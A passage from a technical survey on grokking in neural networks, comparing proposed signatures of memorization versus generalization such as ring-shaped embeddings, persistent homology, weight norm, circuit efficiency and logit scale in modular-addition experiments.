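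Earlier layers may be more useful, since the argument about free hidden vectors becomes less realistic closer to the input. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested how well each layer separates the classes by assigning every example to the nearest class mean at that layer. Networks trained on clean labels separated the classes better at every layer than networks trained on partly corrupted labels, and the intermediate layers were enough to tell the two groups apart. Nearest-mean classification at an intermediate layer also tended to be less affected by the corrupted labels than the full network was. Stephenson and colleagues similarly found that the early layers keep grouping images by content after the last layers have memorized the labels.

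The comparison needs a reference network because a hard dataset with correct labels could also delay separation until the last layers, and because the profile changes during training. In one preliminary run by Hui and colleagues, on 1,000 MNIST images with true labels, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, the layer before it collapsed later, and the first layer collapsed least. Two networks with the same labels could therefore have different profiles only because one had trained for longer.

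## Rings and other ordered embeddings in grokking

In networks that grok modular addition, the input embeddings often end up in a ring. These embeddings are more constrained than the last hidden layer. Each number has one vector, which is used in every equation that contains the number, so an arrangement that suits one equation may ruin another. A large network can arrange its last hidden layer almost freely, which is why neural collapse looks the same for true and random labels.

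### How a circle adds numbers

To add modulo p, a network can place each number k on a circle at the angle 2πfk/p, where f is a whole number called the frequency:

E_k = (cos(2πfk/p), sin(2πfk/p))

The step after p − 1 leads back to 0, just as in modular addition, so adding two numbers means adding their angles. The embeddings contain the cosines and sines of the angles, and two trigonometric identities combine them. With w = 2πf/p:

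cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with f = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart, so 5 lies at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 lies at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97), the position of 2. The score is 1 for the answer 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6. The calculation is the same whether or not 5 + 4 was in the training set.

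The margin shrinks as p grows. For p = 113, a single circle gives the right answer a score of 1 and the closest wrong ones 0.998. Networks widen the margin by adding the scores from several circles with different frequencies, since a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far on another. One trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes this as an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate is in every set.

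### Parallelograms among embeddings

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) begins with a simpler model and ordinary addition. The model adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer. Suppose the model has learned that 6 + 8 = 14 and its embeddings satisfy E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. The decoder then receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so it answers 14 even if 5 + 9 was not in the training set.

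The four embeddings in this example form a parallelogram. In general, Liu and colleagues look for numbers with i + j = m + n and check whether

‖(E_i + E_j) − (E_m + E_n)‖ ≤ δ

for a small tolerance δ. Their representation quality index is the share of all such parallelograms that the embeddings actually form. It is 1 if the numbers lie evenly spaced on a line, and almost certainly 0 if the embeddings are random.

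Training can also create parallelograms. If 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 are both in the training set and the decoder never gives two different inputs the same output, a perfect fit requires E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈. Each such pair of examples adds an equation, and with enough equations, only an evenly spaced line satisfies them all. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues calculated that the training set is likely to provide enough equations once it contains about 40% of the sums. Trained networks began to form the line at about the same share, which would explain why grokking needs a minimum amount of data. Liu and colleagues attribute the delay in generalization to a decoder that learns too fast compared with the embeddings, since it can fit the training sums while the embeddings are still disordered.

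Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted its 256-dimensional embeddings along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot showed no structure while the network was only memorizing, and a ring once it generalized. They caution that no projection is guaranteed to reveal structure, so a plot without visible structure doesn't prove that the embeddings had none.

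The quality index fails on rings. For example, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 both equal 3 modulo 11. On a ring of 11 numbers, E₅ + E₉ and E₆ + E₈ point in the same direction, but their lengths are 0.83 and 1.68, so the four embeddings do not form a parallelogram. A single ring with odd p contains no exact parallelograms of this kind, so a perfect ring scores 0, while a perfect line scores 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that the right notion of distance may depend on the decoder.

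### Fourier components

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the full algorithm of a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the sums modulo 113. They applied the Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different frequencies, to the embeddings in order from 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and the later layers used five of them. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

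They also tested whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

This gave them two measures they could compute at every stage of training. The restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low if the circle algorithm alone solves the task. The excluded loss is the training loss after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network fits its training data by other means, presumably memorization.

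| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, training and test loss are both flat, but the network is already replacing stored answers with the circle algorithm, and its weight norm is falling. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the sudden jump in test accuracy comes late in a gradual process, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution.

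These measures require knowing the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues add that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, and that they have no theory of when the jump will happen.

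### Measuring loops

Persistent homology is a method for finding loops in a cloud of points without choosing a frequency first. It connects any two points that are closer than some distance, fills in every triangle whose three corners are all connected, and gradually increases the distance. A loop appears at the distance where connections first close around a hole, and disappears at the distance where triangles fill the hole. The loop's persistence is the difference between these two distances. For six points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours connect at a distance of 1 and triangles fill the hole at 1.73, so the persistence is 0.73. Randomly scattered points also form loops, but most of these loops fill in soon after they appear.

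*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the embeddings of networks trained on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. In a two-layer transformer with p = 197, the persistence of the strongest loop rose from about 0.08 during memorization to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network generalized. In a network without attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs), it rose from about 0.08 to between 0.29 and 0.35. With less training data, both the rise and generalization came later. Tang and colleagues rescaled every cloud before measuring it, so an increase in the embeddings' overall size can't explain the rise. The measurement also requires no test examples, because the embeddings are part of the weights.

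They also measured the local intrinsic dimension of the hidden vectors in the transformer's second layer, using the same ratio of neighbour distances as Ansuini and colleagues. The dimension rose to between 20 and 25 during memorization and fell to about 5 when the network generalized. The fall shows that the hidden vectors had moved onto a simpler surface, but the shape of that surface can't be determined from its dimension alone.

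The total persistence of all loops was a less consistent measure. It mostly rose with generalization in the embeddings. In the third hidden layer of the network without attention, it rose for p = 197 but fell for the two smaller values of p, where a few strong loops seem to have replaced many weak ones.

To check whether long training alone produces the strong loop, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels. With up to 10% shuffled, the transformer still generalized, and the persistence of the strongest loop in the embeddings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 with test accuracy over the course of training. With 20% or more shuffled, the transformer fitted its training data but did not generalize within 60,000 steps, and the correlation fell to 0.08. A low correlation is expected when test accuracy hardly changes, but the strong loop itself also faded as shuffling increased,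 which is better evidence that long training alone does not produce it. In the network without attention, the correlation weakened more gradually and was still about 0.5 in the deeper layers with half of the labels shuffled.

The result on MNIST was unclear. The strongest loop grew slowly, without a jump, and never stood out from the other loops. Total persistence peaked early and then declined. The lack of a clear ring fits the task, since recognizing digits doesn't require one, but it also makes the measure of little use for telling whether an MNIST network has memorized its training images.

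### Whether the ring comes first

If the ring allows a network to generalize, it should appear no later than the rise in test accuracy, but the evidence on timing is mixed. Nanda and colleagues found that the circle algorithm began forming thousands of epochs before test loss fell. In the transformers that Tang and colleagues studied, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before persistent homology did, while in their network without attention the two changed together. They saved each network only every 500 steps, so the lag in the transformers is only two measurements long.

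In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) argue that a network first memorizes, then learns the symmetries of the task, and finally arranges its embeddings in an orderly shape. For addition, one symmetry is that a + b and b + a have the same answer. They measured how much a network's predictions differ between inputs related by a symmetry, and compared 20 training runs per task. The runs that reached perfect test accuracy were those in which this difference fell below a certain level, although the boundary was somewhat blurred. The ring usually became visible later, once the embeddings had lost most of their extra dimensions. Hwang and Park attribute that last step to weight decay, and showed that a network trained without it on 80% of the sums still generalized.

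A fall in their symmetry measure does not by itself show that symmetry causes generalization. A network that answers every sum correctly treats a + b and b + a alike, however it works, so the measure would fall even if symmetry were only a by-product of generalization.

The studies may also disagree less than they seem to. The restricted loss isolates five particular frequencies and can detect them while they are still a small part of the network. A plot or a persistence measure shows a ring only after it dominates the embeddings. Both orders of events could therefore occur in the same run, with a faint ring before generalization and a clear one after. Liu and colleagues found that some of the final structure was already present in the random starting embeddings, which makes it even harder to date the ring's first appearance.

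### Changing the geometry

Researchers can also interfere with the geometry and see whether the timing of generalization changes. In *How to Tame Grokking*, Kazanskii (2026) penalized networks for spreading their hidden vectors over many dimensions. A layer's penalty is the sum of the variances of its hidden vectors along their principal directions, excluding the d* largest, where d* is the number of dimensions the network may use without penalty. The penalty began after an initial phase of ordinary training.

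In networks without attention trained on addition modulo 97, the penalty cut the average time to generalization from 362,100 steps to 6,900, a factor of 52. In transformers, it sped up generalization by a factor of between 1.5 and 2 on three tasks. The factor of 52 depends on a slow baseline with weak weight decay. Without the penalty, making the weight decay ten times stronger cut the average to 27,200 steps, although this varied a lot between runs.

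The results don't show that a ring was responsible. If the penalty helped by forcing the hidden vectors into a ring, a tight limit should have worked best. But a limit of 64 dimensions, half the width of the layers, worked as well as a limit of 16, and limits of 2 to 8 gave slower and more variable results. Kazanskii instead hypothesizes that the penalty removes room for memorizing solutions that spread over many weak directions.

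Low dimensionality also didn't promptly lead to generalization. Kazanskii measured effective dimensionality as (Σμᵢ)²/Σμᵢ², which is 4 if the variance is spread equally over four directions. In the four baseline runs that generalized, the deepest layer's effective dimensionality fell to half its starting value an average of about 264,000 steps before generalization. Kazanskii's plots show another sharp fall near the transition to generalization, so the halfway mark probably reflects an earlier, less important change.

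The penalty hindered generalization in wider transformers. With a limit of four dimensions, only two of five networks of width 64 and one of five of width 128 generalized within the time allowed. Without the penalty, all ten did. Kazanskii had chosen this limit for networks of width 32 and concludes that it needs retuning for wider ones. The experiments show that compressing the hidden vectors can change when a network generalizes, but Kazanskii does not claim that dimensionality is the only cause.

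Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tried a constraint that suits a ring better. At every step inside a transformer, Yildirim rescaled the hidden vectors to length 1, which places them on a sphere, and limited the size of the output scores. The network could then store information only in the directions of its vectors. On addition modulo 113, the average time to generalization fell from 54,160 epochs to about 2,400, and training and test accuracy rose together. On multiplication, the network generalized about 13 times faster. The constrained networks still used the circle algorithm, since keeping only their five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% accuracy.

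As a control, Yildirim used a task whose solutions don't form a ring: combining two rearrangements of five objects, where the order in which they are applied can change the result. Eight of ten ordinary transformers generalized without the sphere constraint, but none did with it in 100,000 epochs, although all of the constrained ones fitted their training data. Yildirim concludes that the constraint helps only where it matches the symmetry of the task.

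Two of Yildirim's other results make it doubtful that the sphere works by helping a ring to form. First, the delay on addition also disappeared in ordinary transformers without the sphere when Yildirim forced them to give equal attention to every input. Second, when networks with the sphere started training with rings at five frequencies already in their embeddings, the average time fell only from about 2,400 epochs to about 2,100 at the lower of two learning rates, which is within the variation between runs. In that setup, the time doesn't seem to have been spent forming rings in the embeddings.

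### One ring, several algorithms

*The Clock and the Pizza* showed that networks with nearly identical rings can use them differently. The Clock algorithm, described above, multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs. The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have their averages on one line through the centre, so the circle divides into pairs of opposite slices, one pair for each answer. The network needs only absolute values to find the right slices, and ReLU units can compute these easily.

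The Clock algorithm gives candidate c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The Pizza algorithm multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its score also depends on how far apart the inputs are on the circle. Modulo 7, the sums 5 + 4, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all equal 2. With a single circle of frequency 1, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the Pizza gives it 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22. The Pizza's score is lowest for 3 + 6 because the midpoint of their positions on the circle is close to the centre, where the slices meet. Pizza networks make up for this by using several rings. One was right 32.8% of the time with only its strongest ring and 91.4% with three.

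Both algorithms generalize, so their shared ring doesn't make a memorizing network look like a generalizing one. But the ring is limited evidence of which algorithm a network uses. To tell the algorithms apart, *The Clock and the Pizza* measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, and how similarly the network responds to changes in each input.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that Clock and Pizza networks differ in the way *The Clock and the Pizza* claimed. They examined its published models and grouped the first-layer neurons after the attention step by frequency. In both networks, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance within the group they plotted, and the points filled a disc, as expected from adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the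 original Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

They also studied networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead of combining them first. In these networks, the points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A ring has one loop, a disc has none, and a torus has two, so the number of loops to expect in a network that has learned modular addition depends on its design and on the layer. Even a network that answers every sum correctly has no loop in a layer that forms a disc.

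The absence of a clear ring in a network's embeddings is poor evidence of memorization, because many networks that generalize have none. *The Clock and the Pizza* classed embeddings as circular if their four main directions of variation closely followed waves of a single frequency. Among transformers with perfect validation accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer met this criterion, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion may miss some rings, because two equally strong rings can mix in the main directions, but some of the networks that failed it had embeddings on a line or a more complicated curve.

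### Tasks with other shapes

Networks that learn ordinary addition arrange their embeddings along a line, and other tasks produce other shapes. Hwang and Park trained networks to predict the shortest distance between two points of a graph, such as a lattice or a cylinder, and the embeddings matched the graph's layout. In another task, the networks learned only which of two people was older, taller or heavier, and the embeddings reflected that order. A line has no loop, so the persistence of the strongest loop would not distinguish a network that has learned ordinary addition from one that has memorized its examples.

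Fourier analysis also depends on knowing the right order of the symbols. For multiplication modulo 7, the nonzero numbers lie on a ring in the order of the powers of 3: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. Multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list, so 3 × 2, at positions 1 and 2 counting from zero, gives the 6 at position 3. A Fourier transform of the embeddings in the usual order, from 1 to 6, would spread a perfect ring over several frequencies. Persistent homology avoids this problem because it uses only the distances between points, but the researcher still has to know to look for a loop.

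The meaning of a ring also depends on what its points represent. In the autoencoder of Henighan and colleagues, a regular polygon of hidden vectors indicated memorization, because each corner was a stored training example. In modular addition, the points represent numbers that each appear in many equations, and their order on the ring matches the rule the network has to learn.

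## Weight norm

The weight norm can be computed for any network without data, whereas a ring can be found only on some tasks. The argument for using the norm as a signature is that storing examples takes larger weights than applying a rule. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so a network that has stored its training examples can still lower its total loss by switching to the rule. By this reasoning, a falling norm indicates that the network is making the switch.

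### The cost of fitting noise

Linear regression shows why storing labels can require large weights. Suppose there are n training examples with p inputs each, all drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Each label is x·β + ε, where β is the list of true weights and ε is noise with variance σ². If p is larger than n, many weight vectors fit the labels exactly. The shortest of them is

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = Πβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

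Here X has one row per training example, y lists the labels, ε lists the noise in each label, and Π projects onto the n-dimensional space that the examples span. Belkin, Hsu and Xu used this approach to calculate the model's test error in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), and the approach also gives the norm.

Bell-curve inputs favour no direction, so the projection keeps on average a share n/p of ‖β‖². The noise is independent of the inputs and averages to zero, so it simply adds σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Entry i is 1 divided by the squared distance from example i to the space spanned by the other examples. That squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared bell-curve numbers, and its reciprocal averages 1/(p − n − 1). There are n such entries, so for p greater than n + 1

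average of ‖β̂‖² = (n/p)‖β‖² + σ²n/(p − n − 1)

For n = 100, the noise adds 11.1σ² to the squared weight norm at p = 110 but only 0.11σ² at p = 1,000. When p is close to n, each example nearly lies in the span of the others, so the fit needs large weights along the short component outside that span to reproduce the noise in the example's label. When p is smaller than n, the noise adds σ²p/(n − p − 1), which is 10σ² at p = 90. The norm therefore peaks at the interpolation threshold, where p equals n.

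Test error peaks there too, because the noise adds exactly as much to it as to the squared norm. This is double descent in its simplest form. In the paper that named double descent, Belkin and colleagues had already reported smaller norms in larger models. When they fitted ten points using random ReLU features, a scaled norm of the coefficients was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000.

The signal has the opposite effect on test error. Whatever part of β the fit captures adds to the squared norm and lowers the error by the same amount. The table gives averages for n = 100, ‖β‖² = 10 and σ² = 1.

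| Inputs p | Squared norm from signal | Squared norm from noise | Test error above σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| 150 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 200 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

The fit with 1,000 inputs has by far the smallest norm, but it predicts worse than the fits with 150 and 200 inputs because it captures only a tenth of the signal.

The formula also shows that a model with plenty of spare inputs can memorize a few random labels with little increase in its weight norm. With 1,000 inputs, fitting the noise in 10 labels adds 0.01σ² to the squared norm, in 100 labels 0.11σ², and in 500 labels 1.0σ². The norm rises steeply as the model memorizes more labels, much as the weights needed for exact recall did in the toy autoencoder.

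### Test error plotted against the norm

If large weights cause the peak in double descent, plotting test error against the norm instead of model size might remove it. *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives this curve for linear regression and for random feature models, which are networks whose first layer stays random. The curve has no double descent, but it splits into two branches, one for models below the interpolation threshold and one for models above it. For random feature models above the threshold with little regularization, test error rises almost linearly with the squared norm, so a smaller norm indicates a better model.

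Using the norm to predict test error requires knowing which branch a model is on, because the same norm can occur at two model sizes. In the random feature models, the larger model has the lower test error. For linear regression with equally important inputs, the formulas of Wang and colleagues can give the reverse. For example, with ‖β‖² = 10 and σ² = 1, a squared norm of 12 corresponds to a test error of 2 below the threshold and 6 above it. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim that the norm is the best measure of a model's capacity.

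### How weight decay could cause the delay in grokking

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues used the norm to explain why generalization comes so late. They trained networks while rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant, and repeated this for many norms. Plotted against the norm, the training loss has an L shape: it is high when the weights are too small to fit the data and close to zero beyond that. The test loss is often U-shaped, with its lowest point at some norm w_c. A network that starts well above w_c quickly finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The gradient of the training loss almost vanishes there, so weight decay is the main force still moving the network. With weight decay γ, the norm shrinks as

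w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−γt)

and reaches w_c at time ln(w₀/w_c)/γ. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay.

Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned to imitate another network from 100 examples. When the starting weights were twice the standard size, the networks generalized only with weight decay, late with a little and soon with a lot. When the starting weights were half the standard size, they generalized quickly with or without weight decay. The number of steps needed to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, but the number needed to generalize was inversely proportional to it. For transformers learning addition modulo 113, the same proportionality held over about two orders of magnitude.

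Grokking on addition modulo p doesn't require unusually large starting weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to changes in the embeddings. While the embeddings are disordered, the later layers have to sort on the order of p² separate pairs. Once they are ordered, only about p sums remain, so a norm that suited the disordered embeddings is too large. In a transformer, the norm rose during memorization and then fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When Liu and colleagues instead held the norm at 0.8 times its standard starting value, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

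Omnigrok describes the U-shaped curve of test loss against weight norm as common, but does not claim to prove that it holds in general. The U shape implies that reducing the norm below w_c, where test loss is lowest, makes test loss worse. One of the paper's networks, trained to predict a property of molecules, grokked without any weight decay. The paper attributes this to a regularizing effect of the training method itself.

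### Circuit efficiency

Omnigrok describes where generalizing solutions lie but says less about why a rule should need smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) offer a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They use "circuit" for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits, the output scores that the network converts into probabilities. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits make the network more confident and lower the cross-entropy loss further. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller norm, and training gradually strengthens efficient circuits and weakens inefficient ones. Grokking occurs if the rule is more efficient than memorizing but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which both circuits were hard-coded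 and only their strengths could change. Grokking disappeared when they made the rule less efficient or let both circuits grow equally fast.

The weight norm needed to produce logits of a given size should grow with each example a network memorizes, but should stay the same if the network learns a rule. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one set of transformers on random labels and another on enough sums modulo 113 to learn the rule. The norm needed for a given logit size grew with the training set in the memorizing networks but not in the generalizing ones. Results varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than generalizing ones for the same logit size.

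The memorizing and generalizing circuits should need the same weight norm at some critical dataset size, below which memorizing needs less. A network that has already learned the rule should then lose it if training continues on too few examples, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the sums and then continued on a subset. As they made the subset smaller, final test accuracy dropped sharply from near perfect to near zero. The drop came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing the strength doesn't change which circuit needs less norm. Ordinary forgetting is a less natural explanation, since the networks saw no new examples.

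The theory also allows, but doesn't require, the two circuits to end up equally strong near the critical size, which would give partial generalization. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, or 12% to 16% of the table, and at least six ended with clearly intermediate test accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed at an intermediate level for millions of epochs before generalizing fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the partial cases would also have generalized fully with more training. These results are therefore weaker evidence for the theory than the loss of generalization is.

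Ungrokking is a serious problem for the weight norm as a signature. Below the critical dataset size, memorizing needs a smaller norm than generalizing to produce logits of a given size, so weight decay favours it. If the theory is right, the norm needed for a given logit size should fall as the network shifts from generalizing to memorizing.

The theory also depends on weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes occurs without it and call their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, in which case weight decay would only speed up the switch to them.

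### Cases where the norm and generalization come apart

Nanda and colleagues considered weight decay necessary for grokking, partly because networks took much longer to generalize with less of it. But *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that networks trained on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay still grokked, and that their norm rose throughout training. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Golechha (2024), who found grokking on MNIST and film reviews outside the expected range of norms, even without weight decay and with the norm increasing. Golechha concluded that the norm is only correlated with grokking.

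Penalizing a quantity other than the weight norm can have the same effect. Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained networks on 40% of the sums modulo 97. Instead of weight decay, they used a penalty on either the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours weights of exactly zero, or the nuclear norm, which favours weight matrices of low rank. The networks grokked under both penalties. With the penalty on absolute values, the ordinary weight norm increased while the network generalized. Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty. In their theorem, the late phase of training reduces the penalized quantity, and the network generalizes if that quantity is small in a good solution.

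The norm can also fall without the model learning a rule. In one problem, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues trained a model to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a small penalty on absolute values, the model fitted the measurements first and recovered the list much later. In the same kind of problem, with large starting values and weight decay alone, the norm and the error fell abruptly, but the model never found the right list. They call this "grokking without understanding". The regression formula explains why the model failed. With random Gaussian measurements, the shortest exact fit keeps on average only 30/100 of the squared length of the true list, however long training continues.

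Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, compared networks of equal norm. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, removed its smallest weights, and reset the remaining ones to their starting values. When they trained this smaller network again, it generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training data. The delay between the two was shortest when they removed 70% of the weights. Neither full networks with the same starting norm nor networks made equally sparse by other methods generalized sooner than usual.

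The norm alone therefore can't explain the speed-up. But the comparison favors the smaller network, because Minegishi and colleagues chose its connections using a network that had already learned the rule. Connections chosen before the original network had generalized did not lead to full generalization. The pattern of connections evidently contains some information about the rule that a single number for the whole network can't capture.

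### Holding the norm fixed

These cases show that a falling norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization. The norm might still matter in the networks that inspired the argument, which use weight decay and learn modular arithmetic. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of the same width generalized at similar norms, with a spread of 14.5% around the mean. The paper interprets this as a threshold below which a network can reach the generalizing solution.

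In June 2026, Truong and colleagues tested that interpretation by controlling the norm. They first let networks with two layers of weights after the embeddings train freely on addition modulo 59. The networks reached 90% test accuracy at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the training set contained 30% or 65% of the sums. Across their experiments, this norm varied by only 1 to 2% with the size of the training set. With stronger weight decay, it barely changed when they varied the learning rate tenfold.

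They then held the norm at a chosen value by rescaling all the weights after every step. The networks generalized at every value tested for this task. The median time was 1,492 steps at a norm of 46.4, 4,077 at 54.6, 13,426 at 62.8 and 27,925 at 71.0. Over most of this range, the time T grows exponentially:

T ∝ e^(7.6ρ)

where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which free networks generalize. Raising ρ by 0.1 slightly more than doubles the delay. What looks like a threshold in free training is therefore just the norm that networks have usually reached by the time they generalize. At a norm of 71, no network generalized within 20,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that high norms prevent generalization.

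The norm had to stay at the chosen value to have much effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let training continue freely, the time to generalization stayed within about 15% of normal. They could not distinguish the effect of holding the norm low from that of changing the weight decay. They argue that no strength of weight decay produces the same state as holding the norm high, but their comparison used only weight decay of 1 or more. They also report that networks trained with a weight decay of 0.3, without a fixed norm, generalized at a norm of about 63, which is within the range they describe as unreachable.

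*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) casts doubt on the results at the highest norms. Truong repeated two of the experiments with more precise arithmetic. At 1.15 times the normal norm, the results agreed. At 1.25 times, networks with ordinary precision generalized after about 25,000 steps, while those with higher precision had not generalized after 60,000. With ordinary precision, the probability of the right answer had often rounded to exactly 1, which leaves no error to learn from, and Truong concludes that this rounding produced a spurious transition. Rounding may also explain why the exponential curve flattens at high norms.

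### Logit scale

Rescaling the weights changes the logits as well as the norm. Under cross-entropy, the training signal shrinks as the right answer's probability approaches 1. If the right answer's logit is 10 higher than each of the 58 others, the wrong answers have a combined probability of about 0.26%. If all logits grow by half, the lead becomes 15 and that probability falls to about 0.0018%, so the signal is roughly 150 times weaker. A network with large logits could take much longer to generalize for this reason alone.

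Truong separated the two by holding the norm fixed and dividing the logits by a constant, the temperature, before computing the loss. Because the temperature isn't a weight, changing it rescales the logits without changing the norm. The table gives median results for addition modulo 59. The logit scale is the average length of the logit vector after division by the temperature, measured when the network generalizes.

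| Norm relative to free training | Temperature | Logit scale | Steps to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 23.9 | 3,675 |
| 1.15 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 12,600 |
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 6,825 |
| 1.15 | 1.5 | 23.1 | 4,700 |
| 1.15 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 3,450 |

Raising the norm by 15% delayed generalization by 8,925 steps. To see how much of this delay came from the logits, Truong estimated when a network with the raised norm would generalize if its logit scale were returned to 23.9. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives about 5,170 steps, so restoring the logit scale would remove 83% of the delay. For addition modulo 97, the figure was 89%. Across twelve combinations of norm and temperature for each task, the logit scale alone explained about 97% of the variance in the logarithm of the time to generalize, and adding the norm explained only another 1 to 2%.

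Temperature mainly affects the delay before generalization. Over the whole range of temperatures, this delay changed by thousands of steps, while the time to fit the training data changed by at most 50. Truong also checked whether the constant rescaling itself was slowing the networks. He took two identical copies of a network that had memorized its training data, then held the norm of one at its current value and the norm of the other 15% higher. The first generalized after 7,200 further steps and the second after 24,162. Because both copies went through the same rescaling procedure, only the chosen norm could account for the difference.

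Under cross-entropy, then, the logit scale is a more immediate cause of the delay than the norm. The twelve combinations provide less direct evidence for this than the temperature experiment, because Truong measured the logit scale at the moment of generalization instead of setting it in advance. The finding also suggests another reason why Yildirim's transformers generalized faster on modular addition, since the limit on their output scores might have shortened the delay even without the sphere.

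The result doesn't hold for squared error, which penalizes the squared difference between each output and its target. The targets fix how large the outputs should be, so the logit scale stays near its normal value and changing the temperature hardly affects it. Raising the norm by 15% still lengthened the time to generalization, by a factor of 1.9 for addition modulo 59 and 1.7 for addition modulo 97, compared with 3.4 for both tasks under cross-entropy. Truong does not identify the cause of this remaining effect.

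Both papers have the same lead author, and most of the precise estimates come from small networks on modular addition, so independent replication would be valuable. A small transformer responded to temperature in the same direction, but its logits were too erratic to estimate what share of the delay they explained. The results of Truong and colleagues only partly held on sparse parity, where the answer is the product of a few of the inputs, each +1 or −1. The norm at generalization changed with the amount of training data, and holding the norm high had the same effect as weakening the weight decay.

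### What LayerNorm changes

Transformers usually contain LayerNorm or a similar step, which rescales each hidden vector to a standard size. If the weights just before such a step double, the hidden vector doubles and LayerNorm scales it back, so the later layers receive essentially the same input. The norm of those weights therefore has little effect on the logits.

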